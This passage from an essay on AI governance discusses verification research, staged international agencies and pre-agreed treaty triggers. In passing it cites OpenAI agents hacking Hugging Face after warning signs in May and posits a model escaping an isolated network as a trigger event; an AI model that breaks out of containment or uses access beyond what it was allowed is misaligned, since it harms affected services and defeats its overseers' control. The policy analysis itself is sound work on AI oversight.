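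Verification research takes very little of the diplomatic effort that Hanson wanted to save. A few governments could pay engineers to measure a real data centre's power use during training, or to build and attack a prototype of the jointly guarded computer for checking whether operators kept the rules. Nobody would have to accept a limit. If the research succeeded, a later treaty would be easier to negotiate, and if it failed, governments would know not to rely on one. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes monitoring harder, because chips spread to more places and the supply chain becomes less concentrated.

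Hanson's condition is therefore met for notification, safe testing and verification research, and partly met for biological weapons. It isn't met for an agency that licenses training runs, because researchers still disagree about which abilities are too dangerous, and the few proposals with precise limits use compute, which becomes a worse measure every year. Hanson could reply that the clear tasks aren't important enough to justify the effort, but they also require the least effort, and two of them would provide the evidence that people who want to wait say they need.

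### Deciding now what would trigger stronger rules

Governments could take a middle course between creating a strong agency today and doing nothing until a disaster. They could train inspectors, test equipment and draft a treaty, all of which they will need in any case, and agree in advance on what would bring stronger rules into force.

Belfield's plan follows the first half of this approach. His international agency would grow out of the existing network of safety institutes. It would start by testing models, then develop safeguards and monitor whether countries kept them, and only later try out inspections of data centres. The plan for chips would begin with a serial number and a register before anyone audited the owners. Each step would be fairly easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended. But Belfield relies on the early steps to create pressure for the later ones, and that pressure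 may never come, a risk illustrated by the talks on autonomous weapons, which also began with modest steps.

An agreed trigger would create the missing pressure. It needs an observable event, someone to declare that it has happened, and a consequence that follows without new negotiations. For example, governments might agree that if a model escapes from an isolated network in a joint test, its developer must stop training more capable models until inspectors approve its security. Country A and its rivals would then have agreed to the rule before knowing whose model would trigger it.

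A trigger can also appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks there is only a 2% chance that AI will ever set it off should expect the rule to impose, on average, 2% of the burden it would impose if it were certain to take effect. Someone who thinks the trigger will probably be met gets a promise of action in time. Both can sign without settling whose forecast is right, whereas an immediate limit would place the full burden on the sceptic's country at once.

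The event that triggers the agreement has to come before the harm. If the trigger is an accident that kills a thousand people, the agreement only makes the response slightly faster. An ability that appears in a test, or a near miss like the ones in May, is a better trigger, although it's easier to dispute.

Most disputes would be over the evidence, which the developer usually holds. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had emerged in May, so the outside investigators weren't asked to examine most of the period in which OpenAI missed the warnings. OpenAI did publish its own account of those weeks, and it didn't have to invite outside investigators at all. But a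 company would have a stronger reason to limit an investigation to a favourable period if the findings could set off a trigger.

It could also avoid the test that might activate the trigger, or run the test in a way that makes the model look less capable than it is. An agreement could address the first by fixing test dates and treating a missed test as a failed one. The second is harder to prevent, because outside testers would need enough access and computing power to draw out everything the model can do.

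Governments could also change the trigger. A limit is easier to accept when it is several years away than when a country's leading company is about to reach it. At that point, officials will claim that the test was badly designed or that a rival is cheating, and they may be right. If changing the trigger requires everyone's consent, a badly chosen one will stay in force too long, but if a simple majority can change it, it won't restrain anybody for long.

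One solution is to let members correct the test on a fixed schedule, but not in the months after a model has failed it. Another is to make the consequence automatic unless three quarters of the members vote to stop it, as with surprise inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither solution would force the United States or China to obey, since either country could leave the agreement or keep training. The other members would then have to decide whether to punish it, but they would at least know that it had exceeded a limit it had helped to set. They would therefore know much more than they did about OpenAI's agents in May.
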